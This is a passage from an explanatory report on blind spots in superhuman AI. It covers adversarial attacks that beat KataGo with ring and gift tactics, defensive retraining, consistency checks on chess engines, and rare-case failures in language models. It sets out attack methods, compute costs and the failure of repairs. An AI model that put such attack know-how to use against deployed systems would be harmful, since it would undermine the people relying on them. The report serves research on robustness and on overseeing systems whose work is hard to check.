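| KataGo December 2023, known bad positions | Gift | 91% | 512 | 6% | about 1,700 |
| KataGo December 2023, known bad positions | Ring variant | 65% | 4,096 | 13% | about 1,100 |
| KataGo May 2024, more bad positions | Large ring | 75% | 4,096 | 9% | 293 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with stones in atari | 81% | 512 | 5% | about 1,240 |
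| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% | 4,096 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Vision transformer | Ring variant | 78% | 65,536 | 467% | 409 |

The vision transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, so even the attacker's new training alone used nearly three-quarters as much compute as the engine's. That result shows that the weakness survives a change of architecture, but not that it takes little compute to exploit. For the nine-round KataGo, the target's total includes the compute used to train the adversaries it practised against, which makes the attacker's compute look smaller by comparison.

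Training KataGo to resist any one attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's side used 282 GPU-days and the adversary's side 5,114, about eighteen times as much. If each new attack takes so little training to defend against, a developer with enough varied attacks might eventually defend against them all. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, and Tseng and colleagues recommend research on faster ways to do so. The nine rounds of defensive training also made KataGo about 107 rating points weaker in ordinary play than the original, though it remained far stronger than any human.

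Repairs also increased the compute needed to attack KataGo, though not steadily. An attack trained for 750 GPU-days won 65% of games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, while one trained for 1,400 GPU-days won 4% against the nine-round version. Extrapolating roughly from their attack on the May 2023 network, Wang and colleagues guessed that a 90% win rate would take about 10,000 GPU-days. They thought it plausible that giving KataGo much more training of this kind could make exploiting it impractical because of the compute required. But the large ring attack then won 75% of games against a network with nearly five times as much training on bad positions, using 293 extra GPU-days. The compute needed seems to depend heavily on which variant an adversary happens to find, so one attack that required a lot of compute is weak evidence that the next will too.

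Every repair failed to make the engines as robust as humans. An amateur can nearly always stop the ring attacks in time, for example by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring. An amateur can also stop the gift attack by not giving the gift.

### Newer KataGo networks

These results are now more than two years old. The May 2024 target was the last and strongest network of its design that Tseng and colleagues could easily attack. KataGo's training log shows that the first of a new, larger series came out the same month, and a new version of the program followed in April 2025. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks because they would have had to adapt their attack software. No published attack on these networks has been found since, nor has any evidence that they resist a new adversary. Shin Jin-seo's victory in 2026 cannot replace such a test, because he started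 two stones ahead.

### What transfers from the design

These experiments settle the first of the prediction's four claims about other AI, but only for the Go engines they attacked. Those engines had blind spots, and many people have reproduced them. The experiments also show that a search can find blind spots using a modest fraction of the compute needed to train the engine. But that search had advantages that are rare elsewhere. It could run any number of games against an engine that didn't change, and it could start with published early versions of that engine. Most importantly, the rules of Go determine with certainty who won each game. An adversary looking for errors in a language model's answers would have no such signal when nobody can check those answers.

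The evidence is mixed on whether these weaknesses persist after repair. Attacks using ring-shaped groups of stones still worked after three kinds of repair, but repaired engines were sometimes much harder to beat when they searched deeply. Nobody has tried the repair on a very large collection of attacks.

The experiments cannot show how often blind spots cause trouble in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to trigger them. They also don't test other ways of building a strong system. The vision transformer changed the network but kept self-play and tree search, which the other engines that lost to the ring also appear to use. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both name training methods that might do better, including the population methods and the approach behind DeepNash, but neither team attacked a Go engine built with them.

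## Why errors by superhuman players can be proved in board games

Kellin Pelrine is a much weaker player than KataGo, but when he captured its rings of stones and won, anyone who knew the rules could confirm that KataGo had gone wrong. In few other fields can a weaker observer prove a stronger performer wrong this way. This affects how the Go results bear on other AI, because researchers can report only the errors they can demonstrate.

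### Rules, results and replays

Go and chess have exact rules, so a short program can check whether a move was legal or whether a king is in checkmate. Each game also ends, usually within hours, with a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

A single lost game doesn't show which of a hundred moves was the fatal mistake, or even that there was one, since the opponent may have begun with an advantage. The engine's own estimates can provide stronger evidence. Suppose KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99% in ten consecutive games and loses them all. If the estimates were accurate and the games independent, the probability of that would be 1 in 10^20. So either the estimates are badly wrong or KataGo played badly after making them, and an observer can establish this without knowing which move was bad.

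Replaying a game from an earlier position can show which move was the mistake. Someone who suspects that KataGo should have defended its ring at move 150 can restore that position, play the defence and see whether the ring survives. They can easily repeat the test with more visits or a different opponent. A company that followed bad advice can't return to the moment of the decision and try the alternative.

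An engine's verdict on a chess position with up to seven pieces, kings included, can be proved right or wrong, because programs have solved every such position by working backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The programs apply these two rules until no more positions change, and the remaining positions are draws.

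Most positions have too many pieces for this. But an observer who doesn't know the right evaluation can still find contradictions between an engine's evaluations.

### The logic of a consistency check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out this idea for any model whose individual answers people cannot verify. The model *f* gives the answer *f(x)* to a question *x*. A true answer *y* exists, but nobody knows it. The tester needs a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers such that

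if *P(x₁, …, xₙ)* holds, then *Q(y₁, …, yₙ)* must hold.

The tester picks questions that satisfy *P* and collects the model's answers. If *Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))* is false, at least one answer is wrong, because *Q* would hold if they were all correct. The tester can't tell from this which answer is wrong or what the right one would be.

The tester has to understand *P* and *Q* but doesn't have to be good at the task. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that it helps when checking individual outputs is difficult or expensive.

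A single violation proves an error, but a model that passes every check may still be wrong about everything. For example, a useless engine that scored every chess position as a draw would pass all the chess checks below.

### One board, turned around

Suppose a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle (a special move that requires the king and a rook to be on their original squares). White's king is on c1 and a white rook is on a2. Rotating the pieces 180 degrees around the center of the board puts the king on f8, the rook on h7, and every other piece on the square opposite its old one. The same player is still to move.

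The two boards pose the same problem because kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move the same way however the board is turned; only pawns have a fixed forward direction. Each legal move by either side on the first board therefore corresponds to exactly one on the second, and so does each checkmate. Under perfect play, the two boards must have the same result. Here *P* is "the second board is the first one rotated, with no pawns and no castling", and *Q* is "the two values are equal".

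Fluri and colleagues gave boards of this kind to Leela Chess Zero, a self-taught chess engine. In one case, Leela estimated White's chance of winning at 1% on the original board and 71% on the rotated one. With perfect play, White either wins that position or doesn't. If White wins, the first estimate is 99 percentage points too low, and if not, the second is 71 points too high. So even someone who can't evaluate the position knows that one of the estimates is wrong by at least 71 points.

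### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

The study ran Leela at 400 visits per move, a setting at which it already plays at a superhuman level. The setup was deterministic, so a difference between two evaluations could not come from chance. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw, and the study measured the gap between two scores that ought to match:

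- *Board transformations* compare a pawnless board with its rotations and reflections.
- *Position mirroring* swaps the two players' setups, so that White gets Black's position and vice versa. It works for any position.
- *Forced moves* compare the scores before and after a move that is the only legal one. Since the player has no choice, the move can't change the value.
- *Recommended moves* compare the scores before and after the move that Leela itself considers best. If the move really is best, playing it shouldn't change the value either.

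For the last three checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in such games, so for the transformations they generated 200,000 random boards on which each side had the same four pieces. The table shows how often the gap exceeded each size.

| Check | Positions | Gap over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
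|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 19.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small gaps are common and mostly harmless. Random sampling found a gap of 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a certain win, on about 160 of the 200,000 transformed boards, and a guided search found many more.

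The rows aren't quite comparable with one another. The transformation check compares several versions of each board and records the largest gap, which gives the engine more chances to fail than a check that compares only two. Its boards are also random arrangements that would seldom appear in the games an engine plays against itself in training. In the checks on forced and recommended moves, Leela's second search starts one move later, so the second score is based on more information than the first. A gap still proves an error, but it may be an ordinary one that a slightly longer search would correct.

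Some of these errors would have lost Leela the game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black dropped to 0%, because the move lets White force checkmate. The forced checkmate proves, under the rules of chess, that the recommendation was a mistake, which the consistency check alone could not do.

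More search made Leela more consistent. The share of recommended moves with a gap over 0.25 fell from 11.2% with one visit to 0.2% with 400 visits and 0.03% with 3,200. The decline slowed, though. Increasing visits eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap.

### Stockfish, with and without a neural network

Fluri and colleagues repeated the checks on two versions of Stockfish, one with its small neural network and one with an older scoring formula that human experts wrote. They set each version's search to match Leela's strength, which took about 81,000 positions per decision with the network and about 4.1 million with the formula.

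Both versions of Stockfish failed all four checks. On transformed boards, the gap exceeded 0.5 in 1.8% of cases for the network version and 0.4% for the hand-written one. These rates aren't directly comparable with Leela's 0.08% because the engines use different scales. Leela reports a certain win only when it has found a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish does so once its estimated chance of winning is high enough. That pushes Stockfish's scores towards the extremes and widens the gaps.

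The comparison between the two Stockfish versions is more informative. When its search was cut to 81,000 positions, the version with the hand-written evaluation had gaps over 0.5 on 6.9% of transformed boards, so its better record had come from searching more. Fluri and colleagues treat this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. A formula written by people also produces these contradictions, so they aren't specific to neural networks or self-play. They probably arise because any program that estimates a position's value without solving it will sometimes give two different estimates of the same value.

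*Beyond Accuracy* recounts that older work by Méndez and colleagues found that Stockfish gave different evaluations to symmetric versions of the same position. A later team reproduced this at the original search depth of ten moves, counting each side's moves separately, but found Stockfish much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. They report that for each position, the differences disappear beyond some depth. This fits with the Leela results. The evaluations may eventually agree for every position, while at any fixed search budget they still differ for a few.

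The chess failures mostly don't amount to blind spots, at least on this evidence. A blind spot has to recur on demand and be plain to a competent human. The study found scattered positions, with no common feature that would let someone predict the next one. A novice can recognise the contradiction but often couldn't say which evaluation is correct. Nobody in the study used the failures to win a game against Leela. The study does establish that a superhuman engine makes some large errors that a much weaker observer can prove, and that finding them takes relatively little compute. All the Leela experiments together took 73.5 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the adversary that learned to capture KataGo's rings.

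### Where else a weaker observer can prove an error

Formal mathematics comes closest to a board game. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who couldn't have found the proof, or even followed it, can run the program to learn whether the proof holds. But the program only checks what the proof's author has formalised. It can't determine whether the formal statement is the one people cared about, or whether a mathematician's hunch that a conjecture is true or an approach is promising is correct.

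Testers can prove some errors in code. If a program crashes or returns the wrong output, the error is beyond dispute, and they can repeat the test as often as needed. They can also check for consistency. For example, shuffling a list before sorting it should not change the sorted result. A program that passes its tests may still fail on inputs that nobody tried, and no test can show that a program is easy to maintain or does what its users need.

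A forecast can be checked against the outcome only once the date arrives, and nobody can rerun the events. Fluri and colleagues also tested language models' forecasts and legal judgments for contradictions. In both areas, as in a chess middle game, an observer has to rely mainly on contradictions to find errors.

Errors in research judgment are much harder to prove. No rules determine which of two research projects is more worth doing, and most projects give no final result to settle it, because nobody carries out both and compares them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models make this judgment for AI safety research. It used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard because there was no other.

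The researchers had to work hard to get a usable standard. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the proposals. For each topic, four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards among judgments they still felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77% and left 92 pairs.

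The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the others were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Commenters on *TASTE* also doubted that either side could form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could write little before answering.

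One result may point to a consistent flaw in Fable 5. The model agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different topics. Together with its overall score, this implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that addressed the same topic, far fewer than guessing would give. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs models pay too much attention to how closely each proposal answers the question it was meant to address. In Go, someone could check for such a flaw by setting up the positions and playing them out, but here the only way is to ask more researchers, who may share the preferences of those already asked.

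*TASTE* therefore could not identify a superhuman judge. When a Go engine plays a move that every professional dislikes, winning the game can vindicate the move, but a model that detects something the researchers missed loses a point. The filtering makes this worse because it removes the pairs on which researchers disagree, which are presumably where better judgment than theirs would be most useful. This is not a fault in the design, and Baig and colleagues say openly that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

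Other benchmarks have tried to get around the problem:

- *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they collect citations. That avoids asking experts directly, but citations are also the choices of researchers, and they take time to accumulate.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from language models with what whole research communities went on to publish. The models fell well short. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst when experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, which suggests that they were weak ideas and not missed opportunities. Still, the experts come from the same kind of community that had passed those ideas over.
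- *TasteVal* (2026) keeps to judgment about experiments, on which it compares AI systems with human experts.

A model's judgment about experiments is easier to check than its judgment about whole projects, at least when the experiments are quick to run. If a model predicts which of two training methods will work better, someone can try both. A supervisor could look for blind spots in such predictions much as the Go researchers did, but would have far less evidence for checking the model's judgment about which project deserves the effort.

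### What silence outside games is worth

The clearest known blind spots in superhuman systems come from Go. Go engines may be unusually prone to blind spots, Go may make them unusually easy to demonstrate, or both. We can't tell which from the known cases, because these include only blind spots that someone has found and proved.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the probability, before looking at the record, that a system has a blind spot. Let *d* be the probability that people would have found and proved it by now if it existed. If nobody has reported one, the probability becomes

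*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

Suppose a blind spot is as likely as not to exist (*h* = 0.5). In a field where people would almost certainly have discovered it (*d* = 0.9), finding none lowers that probability to about 9%. In a field where people could hardly ever prove one (*d* = 0.05), the probability only falls to about 49%. So the absence of known blind spots in a model's research judgment, for example, is very weak evidence that there are none.

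It is also not evidence that they exist. The formula never gives a result above *h*, however small *d* is. Anyone who expects blind spots in a field where errors are hard to prove needs another reason, such as how the system learned or how similar systems behave where people can check them.

*d* is not large just because errors can be proved, since someone also has to look for them. Every error in Go can be proved, yet years of ordinary play did not reveal the ring weakness.

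The selection effect weakens the argument that blind spots must be peculiar to game engines because researchers have found them there, and it equally weakens any argument from the number of cases found so far. It does not weaken the argument by Gleave and his colleagues that a system with as many advantages as KataGo should have been among the hardest to exploit. One case is enough for that argument, and to answer it critics have to show that KataGo lacks some advantage that other systems have.

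Chess offers every means of proving an error that Go does. Yet Timbers and colleagues could not beat the later versions of the chess engine they attacked, and Fluri and colleagues found scattered contradictions in Leela but nothing like the ring in Go. Difficulty of proof can't explain why they found less in chess, but a weak search for flaws might. The attack by Timbers and colleagues may never have started to work, and the checks on Leela were not designed to find a way of winning.

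## Whether narrow training data explains the blind spots

The strongest reason to think that the Go results apply only to Go is that the engines' training data was narrow. KataGo learned from games against itself, in which neither side had any reason to build the rings that its attackers build. Language models start with pretraining on an enormous variety of text. If KataGo misjudges rings only because its training data included so few, a system trained on more varied data may have far fewer gaps of this kind.

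This argument works only if a scarcity of relevant training examples caused the failures in Go and varied text leaves few such gaps. There is good evidence that scarcity contributed to the Go failures, although it was not the only cause. The evidence that varied text solves the problem is much weaker.

### How a network could miscount a ring

David Wu, KataGo's developer, explained the ring weakness in comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He compared a convolutional network to a game of telephone because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points.

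Suppose the network has to count the liberties of a long chain of stones running from west to east. One stone in the middle has one liberty of its own. A count of 3 arrives from its eastern neighbour, so the network adds 1 and passes 4 west. A count of 1 arrives from its western neighbour, so the network adds 1 and passes 2 east. The stone's total is its own liberty plus the two incoming counts, which makes 5. A count never returns to the neighbour it came from, so this method also works for a group that branches like a tree.

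In a ring, a count passed on from one stone eventually returns to it from the other side. The count already includes that stone's liberties, but the network adds them again, so a ring with six liberties is counted as having twelve after two trips around. The group looks far safer than it is, so KataGo plays elsewhere. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are extremely common.

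A correct method would record which points it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a set of connected points without recording where it has been. Such code works on trees but fails on loops. The correct method takes more of the neural network's capacity and is harder to learn. If large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, learning it barely reduces the average loss.

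Even that figure may overstate how often the mistake matters. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, who posts there as lightvector, notes that large rings often have enough liberties or eyes to survive anyway, so the wrong count still leads to the right verdict. Notable cases come up only every few years in top professional play, and Go commentators treat them as news.

The explainer's author doubted that this fully explained the problem, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that in many positions the misjudgement disappears when the board is edited so that the surrounding group no longer connects back to itself in a ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside. Wu also ran three other engines, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on test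 positions, and all badly misjudged rings.

These tests make it very likely that the loop itself causes the error. The counting method is more of a guess, because Wu inferred it from the engine's behaviour, not the network's inner workings. Wu was more than 70% confident that it was roughly right, or at least that the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data was the main reason.

### What happened when rings became less rare

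If the blind spot comes from a scarcity of rings in the training games, adding more should help. KataGo's developers do this by seeding, or starting some self-play games from chosen positions. According to Tseng and colleagues, the seeded share grew from 0.08% of games to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring. Wu reported that after two months of seeding, KataGo's evaluations of many of these positions had changed dramatically and it was still improving. That supports the low estimate of how often rings arise naturally, because adding so few would have changed little if tenths of a percent of ordinary games had already contained them.

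Seeding had already worked on another blind spot. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from KataGo's early days on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, describes training KataGo on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider the problem the hardest ever composed in Go, and as far as KataGo's developers knew, every earlier engine had failed almost completely to understand it. They trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics chips, starting about 70% of the games from positions in the problem, without showing it which moves people thought best.

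KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found. It also proposed new moves that would turn a three-point win for Black into a one- or two-point win for White. So the same type of network and self-play training could learn at least one position that no engine had been able to handle. But this took a week of training devoted mostly to one problem, and the skill apparently did not generalize. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, based on a podcast interview, lists both this problem and circular groups among the things Go AI still struggles with.

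The transformer engine provided an accidental test of the reverse case when it lost a game to a professional in the Flying Dagger opening, because its training lacked the positions that had fixed the same weakness in KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, reports that the professional agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, which the engine won.

The weakness to rings has been harder to fix. New variants of the attack still beat KataGo after more than a year of seeding. New variants also succeeded after the nine-round repair, even though it included so many training games against a ring-building adversary that rings were no longer scarce.

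Wu responded in 2024 that a large number of examples can still lack variety. A ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be racing against a group outside it, or have another ring inside it. These features combine into an enormous number of tactical situations, and an adversary that repeats one winning variant exposes KataGo to very few of them. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. In Wu's view, the problem is that skill at ordinary races does not carry over well enough to races involving rings.

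This reply keeps the data explanation viable but also changes it. Rings were scarce in KataGo's training data, but scarcity does not explain why a network that has seen vast numbers of capturing races needs separate training on rings, when a person who can count liberties can simply count them again. This failure to generalise fits a rival explanation, which holds that training produces methods that work on nearly all of the data, and that such methods leave exploitable errors whatever the data are.

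The gift attack raises a similar difficulty. Wu says the choice of rule against repeating positions makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape used in the attack appears fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, which makes giving up the two stones harmless. When Wu changed the repetition rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions did not change. KataGo had apparently learned that the shape is harmless and the rule irrelevant, both of which are nearly always true. The flaw involves a rare exception to a common shape, so nobody could have found it by looking for shapes missing from the training games.

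### Separating the network from its data

Wu attributes the blind spot to both the convolutional network and the shortage of rings in the training data. The transformer engine provides a test of the network's role, because it does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said beforehand that the result could go either way. The engine lost to ring attacks and misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the cause must be self-play or something about deep learning in general.

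In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu (a different Wu) and colleagues (2024) trained two small networks on the same million games by strong human players, instead of on self-play. Both networks had ten blocks. One was purely convolutional, while the other had three transformer blocks among its ten. Each network then played 720 games against the original ring adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring.

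The attack beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. Learning from human games did not protect the convolutional network, presumably because people seldom build large rings either. This is evidence against self-play being the only cause. The two networks also had identical data, so the threefold difference must come from their design. A mixed design evidently helps, although replacing the convolutions entirely did not protect the engine that Tseng and colleagues built.

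The comparison has limits. The networks were about as strong as some of KataGo's small early networks, and Ju and colleagues did not show that either was superhuman. The adversary had trained against a different opponent, so an adversary trained against the mixed network might do much better against it.

The same study found that the convolutional network did badly on ladders, which scarce training data can hardly explain. These zigzag chases are common, and Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladder positions from their human games. They then trained a small add-on to predict from each network, without changing it, whether the chased stones would escape. On a set with equal numbers of escapes and captures, the add-on was right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. Ladders are difficult because the outcome depends on a long sequence of moves that may cross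 the whole board. Some weaknesses thus seem to come from the difficulty of the computation and others from the rarity of the positions in training, and rings probably involve both.

### Rare tasks and rare answers in language models

Pretraining text covers far more than Go games do, but people also use language models for a much wider range of tasks. Varied text contains a huge number of different kinds of situations, most of them rare, so whether this breadth helps depends on how well a model handles the rare ones.

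In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better on common tasks and common answers, even when frequency has no bearing on which answer is correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12 in internet text, although someone who can decode one can decode the other. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced a fluent, unrelated sentence.

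The table gives some of GPT-4's scores. The counting result comes from the summary in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

| Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher whose answer is a likely or an unlikely sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words to give a likely or an unlikely sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters when the answer is 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
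| Translating into the usual or an unusual version of Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% | 23% |

Despite its varied training data, GPT-4 did worse on rare cases. On some tasks, such as counting, it looks reliable to anyone who tests it with a common answer. But these failures are not blind spots in a superhuman system, since GPT-4 decoded barely half of the ciphers even when the answer was a likely sentence.

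Later studies found similar patterns. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gave 11 language models 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions that require the same kind of reasoning but have different answers. The best models solved nearly all of the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they gave the original puzzle's solution. Prompting the models to think in a structured way narrowed the gap but did not close it.

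In *CipherBank* (2025), models often decoded part of a message and guessed the rest from context, sometimes writing a synonym of the correct word. Adding noise to the hidden messages made guessing harder and lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 from 59 to 25 and that of OpenAI's o1-mini from 24 to 6. Like KataGo's liberty count, guessing from context gives the right answer on ordinary material.

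But rarity does not always cause errors. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) tested whether three early models handled grammar better with common nouns than with rare ones. Some nouns were more than 10,000 times as common as others, yet frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. A rare noun follows the same grammar as a common one, so a model that has learned the rule needs only a few examples of the noun. This suggests a rare case is dangerous when the method a model learned from common cases gives the wrong answer for it, as KataGo's method does for rings.

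### Chess models that learned from records of games

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) applied the method of the Go attacks to networks that learned much as language models do. They trained 24 networks on written records of chess games, each with 86 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, an early language model. The networks never played against themselves and did not search. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the networks would always choose a legal move.

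On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity built an adversary that plays only legal moves and picks the one most likely to make the network reply illegally. Each attack began after ten moves of a game from the network's own training data. All 24 networks made an illegal move in at least one game against the adversary, and most did so in nearly every game.

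Training on more games consistently made the networks more resistant, as the data explanation predicts. The most resistant networks were trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The adversary forced an illegal move in just under 40% of games against one of these networks that had ordinary next-token training. The network was more vulnerable in unfamiliar positions. When the attack began after 20 random legal moves, the success rate rose to 67%, and after 60 it rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity think a network trained on sensible games tends to steer play back towards the kinds of position it knows.

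More varied training data did not fix the problem by itself. A similar network that learned from ten million games of random legal moves, which cover a much wider range of positions, made an illegal move in 97% of games against the adversary. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks started from different positions and had different amounts of data. Although the rules of chess don't change as a game gets longer, many of the networks also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

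The study shows that a gap between average and worst-case performance can arise without self-play or search. It provides less evidence about varied pretraining, because these networks were small and trained only on chess. A critic of the Go analogy could fairly call them another case of narrow data.

### Whether later training narrows the data again

After pretraining, developers train current language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model's own attempts become its training data, as in self-play, and developers favour tasks that a program can grade. Anyone who thinks the Go results carry over can therefore argue that training does not stay as broad as it was in pretraining, and that a habit that never lowers the model's score during this later stage goes uncorrected, as KataGo's did.

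The parallel between KataGo and language models is imperfect. KataGo started with random weights and trained only on positions from its own play. A language model starts reinforcement learning with what it learned from text, and people choose its tasks, so they can add a kind of task if they notice it is missing.

The most relevant evidence concerns o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that was among the first to receive extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of their earlier tests. It improved most on rare versions of tasks, which should have suffered most if reinforcement learning had narrowed its abilities. For example, it scored 99.9% when asked to form acronyms from the second letter of each word, and 100% with the usual first letter.

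However, o1's performance still depended on rarity. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% when the answer was a likely sentence to 47% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues also suspected that the rare versions of tasks looked as easy as the common ones only because the tests were too easy, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was clearly better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the answers to the cipher test were less predictable, a shift of 12 was again harder than a shift of 13, a weakness that an easier test would have missed.

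*Strategy-Induct* (2026) suggests that models may sometimes fail to use a correct method they have learned. Automatically written instructions for decoding ciphers helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they specified what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. The instructions also helped some of the weaker reasoning models.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning reduced the effect of rarity, at least on puzzles with clear steps, which o1's training was meant to help with. The worry is about tasks that such training leaves out, which the o1 study did not test. These models are also old, and current ones may decode such ciphers almost perfectly. A better test would compare one model's errors before and after reinforcement learning on rare tasks unlike any in that training.

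### Predictions that would separate the explanations

The two explanations predict different results when KataGo trains on enough different rings. A post in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* described both possibilities soon after the first attacks. Go engines might be like image classifiers, which can train on one set of misleading images and remain just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. Or each weakness might be a concept that an engine can learn, so developers could fix them one by one until no obvious ones remain. The post's author leaned towards the second, more hopeful view because every attack up to then had fallen into a clear category. Attackers have since found one new category, the gift attack, and many new kinds of ring, but these findings don't settle which view is right.

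A direct test would be to generate ring positions at random across all the features Wu lists, leave out certain combinations, and train the engine on the rest. If the engine then handled the missing combinations and a newly trained adversary could not beat it with rings, lack of variety in the training data would have been the main problem. If the adversary still succeeded after the engine had trained on millions of varied examples, the general explanation would be much more plausible. One forum member suggested that a simple way to get examples would be to play Go on a board whose opposite edges join, where groups wrap round on themselves much more often.

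The explanations also predict blind spots in different places. If scarce data cause blind spots, they should cluster in situations that are rare in training, and searching common situations just as hard should reveal few. Ladders are already evidence against the strongest version of this claim. To test it in language models, researchers could choose a field in which a model outperforms people, sort questions by how often similar ones appear in the model's pretraining text, and attack the common and rare ones with equal effort. They would need access to that text, so the model's developers are best placed to run the test.

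If blind spots occur mostly in rare situations, a supervisor who cannot check a model's work can still judge which answers to suspect by how unusual the task is. The gift attack shows the risk of relying on this too much, since the position looked ordinary but was dangerous because of one rule that hardly ever matters.

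## Whether larger networks and more thinking time remove blind spots

KataGo's networks are far smaller than the largest language models, and they may be too small to avoid the ring weakness. This fits David Wu's explanation that counting a loop correctly takes more of a network's capacity than the shortcut does. A much larger network might have enough capacity for the correct method, and might learn it from fewer examples.

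Thinking time could matter as much as size. KataGo plays better when it searches more, and many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If increasing either one removed blind spots, the Go results would be a warning mainly about small systems and those given little time to think.

### How small the engines are

KataGo's training site lists each network's number of blocks, which are groups of layers, and number of channels, which are the values the network stores for each point on the board, but it gives no parameter counts. A convolutional network's parameter count grows roughly with the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so one known count can be used to estimate the counts of other networks of the same design. *Recent Releases of katagomo*, hzyhhzy's list of adaptations of KataGo to other games, gives 22 million parameters for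 an 18-block network. The estimates below start from that count and from the 47 million parameters of the KataGo network that lost to the original ring attack.

| KataGo network | Blocks | Channels | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, first to lose to the ring | 40 | 256 | 47 million |
| May 2023, attacked after early repairs | 60 | 320 | about 110 million (estimate) |
| December 2023 and May 2024, attacked after further repairs | 18 | 384 | about 22 million |
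| First of a larger series, May 2024 | 28 | 512 | about 60 million (estimate) |
| Largest main-run network, April 2026 | 40 | 768 | about 200 million (estimate) |
| Transformer, top-rated in autumn 2026 | 11 | 768 | about 80 million (rough estimate) |

The last estimate assumes that each block has the standard transformer design. KataGo's developers added support for transformers in version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, and called them stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Self-play switched to them about a month later. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers.

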